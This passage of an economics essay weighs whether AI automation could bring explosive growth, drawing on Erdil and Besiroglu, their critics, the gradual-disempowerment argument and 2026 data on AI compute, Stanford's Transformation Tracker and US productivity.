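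On construction, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15. Explosive growth, which they define as 30 per cent a year, is only twice that peak. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that China started from a much lower base and could copy factories that already existed elsewhere, while the richest economies would have to invent some of what they built. Binder's industry-by-industry estimates are better evidence on this point than the Chinese record, and in them construction delays added only a few months to the doubling time.

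Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance that an unforeseen bottleneck appears. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slowing population growth, has appeared in that time. A standard rule for rare events then gives a 40 per cent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the real chance is lower, but a single past case is too little evidence for a precise figure.

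Shortages of land or energy would limit output without necessarily keeping people employed. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource made the outlook for wages worse. A shortage would keep people in work only if it made machine workers expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people save a fifth of output, explosive growth requires a digital worker to cost less than about $15,000. By a middling estimate of the human brain's computing power, hardware to match it cost about that much at 2023 chip prices, not counting a robot body. By a high estimate, it cost ten times as much, and explosive growth would then look unlikely. But if the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, a tenfold gap closes in a little over eight years.

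### Returns a little below one

The simple formula for growth under full automation assumes that doubling the number of machines doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this a knife-edge assumption. If output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ is capital including digital workers, then steady growth from accumulation alone requires $\alpha$ to be exactly 1. If $\alpha$ is slightly lower, growth eventually stops, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity.

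The objection is correct about the very long run, but that can be a long way off. The table shows the fast case from the full-automation example, where capital initially grows by 30 per cent a year, with only $\alpha$ changed.

| $\alpha$ | Growth once capital is 10 times larger | Growth once capital is 100 times larger | Capital stops growing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | Never |
| 0.95 | 26% | 23% | About $10^{17}$ times its starting level |
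| 0.68 | 12% | 3% | About 440 times its starting level |

With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the Earth would run out of room long before diminishing returns mattered much, whereas at 0.68 they matter within a few doublings.

Erdil and Besiroglu chose 0.68 for a different reason. Their model economy also pays for research, and Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 per cent. When $\alpha$ is 0.68, doubling all the machines, buildings and digital workers raises output by 60 per cent, so doubling research as well doubles output ($1.6 \times 1.25 = 2$). They conclude that growth accelerates at any $\alpha$ above 0.68, not just at one exact value.

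The Foundation replies that the returns to research will not stay at that level. It cites the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, but Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation already includes that decline. Its better argument is that nobody knows whether returns measured over decades of human research would hold with a thousand times the effort. A better way to make pizza doesn't help anyone make hamburgers, and once people have had enough pizza, researchers have to start again on another product. The Foundation expects AI to bring a large but temporary speed-up. It thinks each year's progress adds a roughly fixed *amount* to productivity, so the percentage growth rate falls as the economy gets richer.

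Another weakness in Erdil and Besiroglu's reply is that $\alpha$ need not stay constant. If land or energy is hard to replace, its share of income rises as everything else becomes abundant, and the returns to adding more machines fall. $\alpha$ could therefore start well above 0.68 and later drop below it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration might be short and might stop before growth reached 30 per cent. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warn against high confidence in that estimate.

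### Laws and customers

People could also decide to keep some work for themselves. Governments could limit the size of AI training runs, ban unsupervised AI from courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to restrict training data. Firms might hold back if they couldn't trust the systems. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that all such choices have the same effect as tasks that machines can't do. In their model, if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and $\sigma$ were a third, automating the rest would raise output about eightfold. Growth would then stay below 30 per cent a year unless the automation took less than about eight years.

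Jones suggests that governments might want to go slowly because AI could do serious harm before it brings most of its benefits. Nearly all the weak links must be removed before growth speeds up, but an attacker needs to break only one to do harm. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system, for example, could do great damage long before AI had made anyone much richer. AI companies wouldn't bear all the harm themselves, and Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety.

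Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the possible gains are enormous and states would fear falling behind militarily. If one of two equal economies grew by 2.5 per cent a year and the other by 10, the second would be about four times as large after twenty years. Limits on computing power would also become harder to enforce. They cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the same system would need a tenth as much within two and a half to four and a half years.

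Their historical example is weaker. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers got around the ban. England wanted to keep the machines for itself, so the ban's failure is weak evidence about whether a country can limit its own use of a technology, as several have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because its military and economic advantages would be so large.

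Whether a rule requiring human labour survives competition probably depends on the work. Requiring human teachers for children costs a country some money, but no foreign rival can undercut a local kindergarten. A rule that factories must employ people is much harder to keep if their products compete with imports. For weapons and chips, any country that kept people in the process would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Such rules could therefore preserve many human jobs in care, teaching and the courts without keeping the fastest-growing parts of the economy dependent on people.

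Some jobs may survive without legal protection because customers prefer to be served by people. Machines can already pour coffee, yet the Foundation notes that baristas in Washington, DC, earn over $17 an hour plus tips, compared with an average wage of two or three dollars in India, because their customers are rich. Suppose output rose a hundredfold, people consumed half of it, and they spent a fifth of their consumption on services from other people. If workers' share of income started at 60 per cent, it would fall to 10 per cent, but their total pay would be almost 17 times higher. Pay would rise this way only if ordinary people or the owners of machines had money to spend and wanted human company enough to pay for it.

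### When institutions no longer need people

If competition does win, people may lose more than their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that they could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. The argument includes Binder's warning about states that no longer need their citizens, but also covers firms, which treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers and customers. Replacing people can look sensible at each step, because a firm or ministry that keeps slower human decision-makers falls behind one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce each other, because those who gain wealth from automation can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder for everyone else to reverse.

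Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure similar to the competitive ratchet that may have spread farming, since neither requires anyone to prefer the result. They don't measure this pressure, so it is hard to say how strong it would be or how long it would take to have an effect.

The Foundation's older essay argues that production has no value unless someone wants the result, so people would remain essential as consumers even if machines did all the work. It says that if owners spent all their income on building more machines, goods would go unsold and profits would collapse. This is only partly reassuring, because the consumers could be a small number of owners, and governments could buy any quantity of weapons and computing power regardless of what most citizens want.

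A better objection is that institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their labour. Pensioners do no paid work but have great influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the revenue, unlike citizens of the oil-rich states in Binder's comparison. People who had secure voting rights and some ownership before the machines arrived might keep both, especially if they had capable AI systems of their own to advise them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights depend on human officials, judges and police, whom AI could also replace.

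## Is a shift from human to machine labour visible in the data?

If digital minds are becoming a new base, machine labour should already be small but growing fast, and total growth should speed up only later, as in the example of two bases that add up. Rapid growth in computing alongside ordinary economic growth would therefore fit an early stage of the shift. The same pattern would be just as likely to fit a future in which machines never replace people on a large scale, so economists also look at who earns the income and what kinds of capital firms own.

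### Chips, agents and hours of work

Every digital worker needs a chip to run on. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

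Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled during 2025. Human labour grows far more slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hours worked in American business outside farming have risen by 0.4 per cent a year since the end of 2019. At that rate, they would take about 175 years to double.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster than computing power. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model that can carry out tasks such as writing software. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), this capacity rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic speed, and the index in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) takes account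 of all three.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many hours of work AI hardware could support. They calculate how many chips can be made from projected shipments, from 2025 to 2027, of the memory that limits chip production, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Running the most capable models day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

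### Why a chip count is not a headcount

The estimate depends heavily on which model the chips run. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough to match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. That is at least 11 times as many hours as in the first estimate. Neither figure accounts for the quality of the work, and an agent may finish a person's day of work in minutes or do it incorrectly.

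Many chips also do no work for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' computing power between research, training new models and running finished ones. Only running finished models resembles a worker on the job, and training is closer to schooling. Epoch AI estimates the chip totals from company reports, analysts and the press, and counts each chip at its peak speed, which real tasks rarely reach.

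Customer spending is a better guide to how much human work the machines can replace. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which would be less than 1 per cent of world output. Li and Bye calculate that the projected hardware could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at present prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. The companies therefore seem to be building for more demand than recent growth would provide, and Li and Bye warn of a possible glut.

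In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds instead that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. Both findings can be right, because people may want far more AI output at next year's lower prices but be unwilling to pay this year's prices for it.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In the 2021 version of his paper on an economic singularity, Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether rapid, automation-driven growth was approaching. He concluded from them that "the economic singularity is not near". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) introduces the Transformation Tracker, a set of regularly updated indicators that includes three of the six tests.

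| Nordhaus's sign | Connection with automation | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are gross substitutes | Growth can continue without more workers | Leaves it out, because regular estimates are hard to make and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Machines improve faster than people | Keeps it |
| Capital's share of income rises | Owners of machines earn what workers used to earn | Keeps it |
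| Capital grows faster than output | Machines pile up | Leaves it out, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Computers and software do more of the work | Keeps it |
| More productivity growth escapes official accounts | Statisticians miss new or free products | Leaves it out for now, for lack of regular data |

The growth formula for an automated economy supports dropping the fourth test. In the slow case, with 3 per cent growth, the economy had about 3.1 units of capital for each unit of yearly output. In the fast case, with 30 per cent growth, it had only 1.4, because each machine produced more. The ratio of capital to output might well rise at first, while companies build data centres that don't yet produce much, and fall later if automation succeeds.

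The Lab added output growth, labour productivity, energy use and real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. More productive machines would also push interest rates up.

### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The most original addition is what the Lab calls the network-adjusted private capital share. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, including the owners of the firm's suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. In the usual notation for such chains,

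$$c_i = k_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,c_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the adjusted share for industry $i$, $k_i$ is the part of each dollar of sales that the industry pays to its own capital, and $a_{ij}$ is the part it pays to supplier industry $j$.

Suppose a maker of servers pays 10 cents of each dollar of revenue to its workers, 40 to its owners and 50 to parts suppliers. The suppliers pay 30 cents of each dollar to workers, 30 to owners and 40 to other firms like themselves.

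1. For the suppliers, $c = 0.3 + 0.4c$, so half of every dollar they receive eventually goes to capital.
2. For the server maker, $c = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

More than a third of a server's price goes to people for their work, when the factory's suppliers are included. The factory alone seems highly automated, because owners get four fifths of what it pays to workers and owners combined.

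At 100 per cent, nobody at any stage would earn anything for labour. If that were true of the industries that make machines, machines could make more machines without human help, as Binder's estimates of an industrial explosion assume. A share of 95 per cent would fall well short of this, because if each new machine still took a fixed amount of human work, doubling the number of machines built would take twice as many workers. The Lab puts shares on a scale that stretches near the top (the logarithm of $c/(1-c)$), so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts nearly four times as much as one from 50 to 55.

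Capital's share can be high even where human labour is still needed. Accounts of this kind usually treat profits as income from capital, so a chip designer that raised its prices because it had no close rivals could push up the share without replacing any workers. A toll bridge with automatic gates could pay nearly all its income to its owners even though people built it. The Lab tracks both the highest share in any industry and the share in electronics manufacturing. The electronics share is more informative because an automated economy would need electronics in order to grow.

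### Twelve readings

The Lab classifies each indicator by comparing it with its own past. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for random deviations that persist over time. Then it simulates the values that might have followed if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 trend level. If the indicator's average over the latest year falls in the top 5 per cent of these simulations, the Lab counts it as strong evidence of transformation. The next 15 per cent counts as mild evidence, the bottom 20 per cent as contradictory evidence, and everything else as neutral.

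In the update of 1 July 2026, two indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral:

| Indicator | Evidence | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continues to rise, as before |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Continues to rise, as before |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but within its past range |
| Information equipment as a share of equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
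| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Recovered after the pandemic and rising |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Growing slightly faster |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Capital's adjusted share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's adjusted share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
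| Energy consumption | Neutral | Near its average |

The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its two strong readings are less impressive than they sound, because the Lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so one that was already rising can score as strong by continuing to rise. The Lab chose this comparison deliberately so that lasting trends would count as evidence, and it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. AI agents probably did not cause the rise in capital's share before 2019.

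Six readings above neutral are still more than chance would usually produce. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would reach mild or strong on average, and six or more would do so about one time in fifty. But the indicators overlap a good deal, since three of them measure information capital and research in slightly different ways, so the true probability is higher than one in fifty.

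The data on equipment and electronics fit the thesis worst. Firms own far more computing power than in the early 2000s, yet information equipment still makes up about the same share of their equipment's value. Electronics manufacturing also depends on paid labour about as much as before.

### American output, productivity and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest figures, revised on 8 December 2026, look more dramatic at first. They cover business outside farming and leave out government.

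| Growth, per cent a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Year to third quarter | Since the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Hours worked | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Labour's share of output was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Fast growth in output with no growth in hours is what automation would look like, but single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth for the same quarter at 3.6 per cent. Over the whole year, output grew slightly more slowly than its average since 2019. The AI boom can also raise output without replacing labour, because building a data centre counts as output whatever its computers go on to do.

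Productivity growth since 2019 has been well above the 1.5 per cent a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the recent strength to investment in equipment and research, and to the many workers who found better jobs after the pandemic, stayed in them longer, and got better at the work. Some of the new equipment presumably runs AI, so this explanation is consistent with AI making workers more productive, but it doesn't require AI to be replacing them.

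Labour's share fell because hourly pay after inflation rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. Profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent. A simple explanation is that firms raised prices or cut costs before workers could negotiate higher wages. Kathy Bostjancic of Nationwide told Marketplace that inflation was eroding pay rises, and that productivity gains should allow firms to pay more in the long run. On that view, labour should recover some of its share once inflation cools, whereas the share should keep falling if machines are replacing workers.

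### Readings that would change the picture

Total growth will be a poor guide to whether work is shifting from people to machines for some time. In Jones and Tonetti's forecast, paths with very different endings look almost the same for decades, so a few more years of growth at 2 or 3 per cent would be weak evidence for or against such a shift. Productivity growth of 5 per cent for three or four years, with hours flat, would be much harder to explain without automation. That rate would be more than twice the average since 1947, and workers can't keep gaining that much from settling into their jobs.

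Computing's share of income is a better test, as it was for earlier hardware. If annual sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold each year, they will reach nearly a hundred times today's level in five years. A clear rise in computing's share of income by then would support the thesis. If the share were flat or falling, that would be strong evidence that something else, probably human labour, still limits output.

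One or two years of a high share won't establish a shift, because building booms raise the share temporarily, as the dot-com boom did. AI companies' revenue may be an earlier sign. If it falls far short of what their hardware could earn and chips stand idle, machine labour will have grown faster than the demand for it.

Capital's adjusted share in electronics is the measure to watch for the stronger forecast, that machines will reproduce without people. For that forecast to hold, the share would have to rise well above its past range and keep rising, and wages would also have to disappear from the suppliers' costs. If AI agents become far more capable over the next five years and the share still doesn't move, the people who build chips and servers will have been harder to replace than the forecast assumes.
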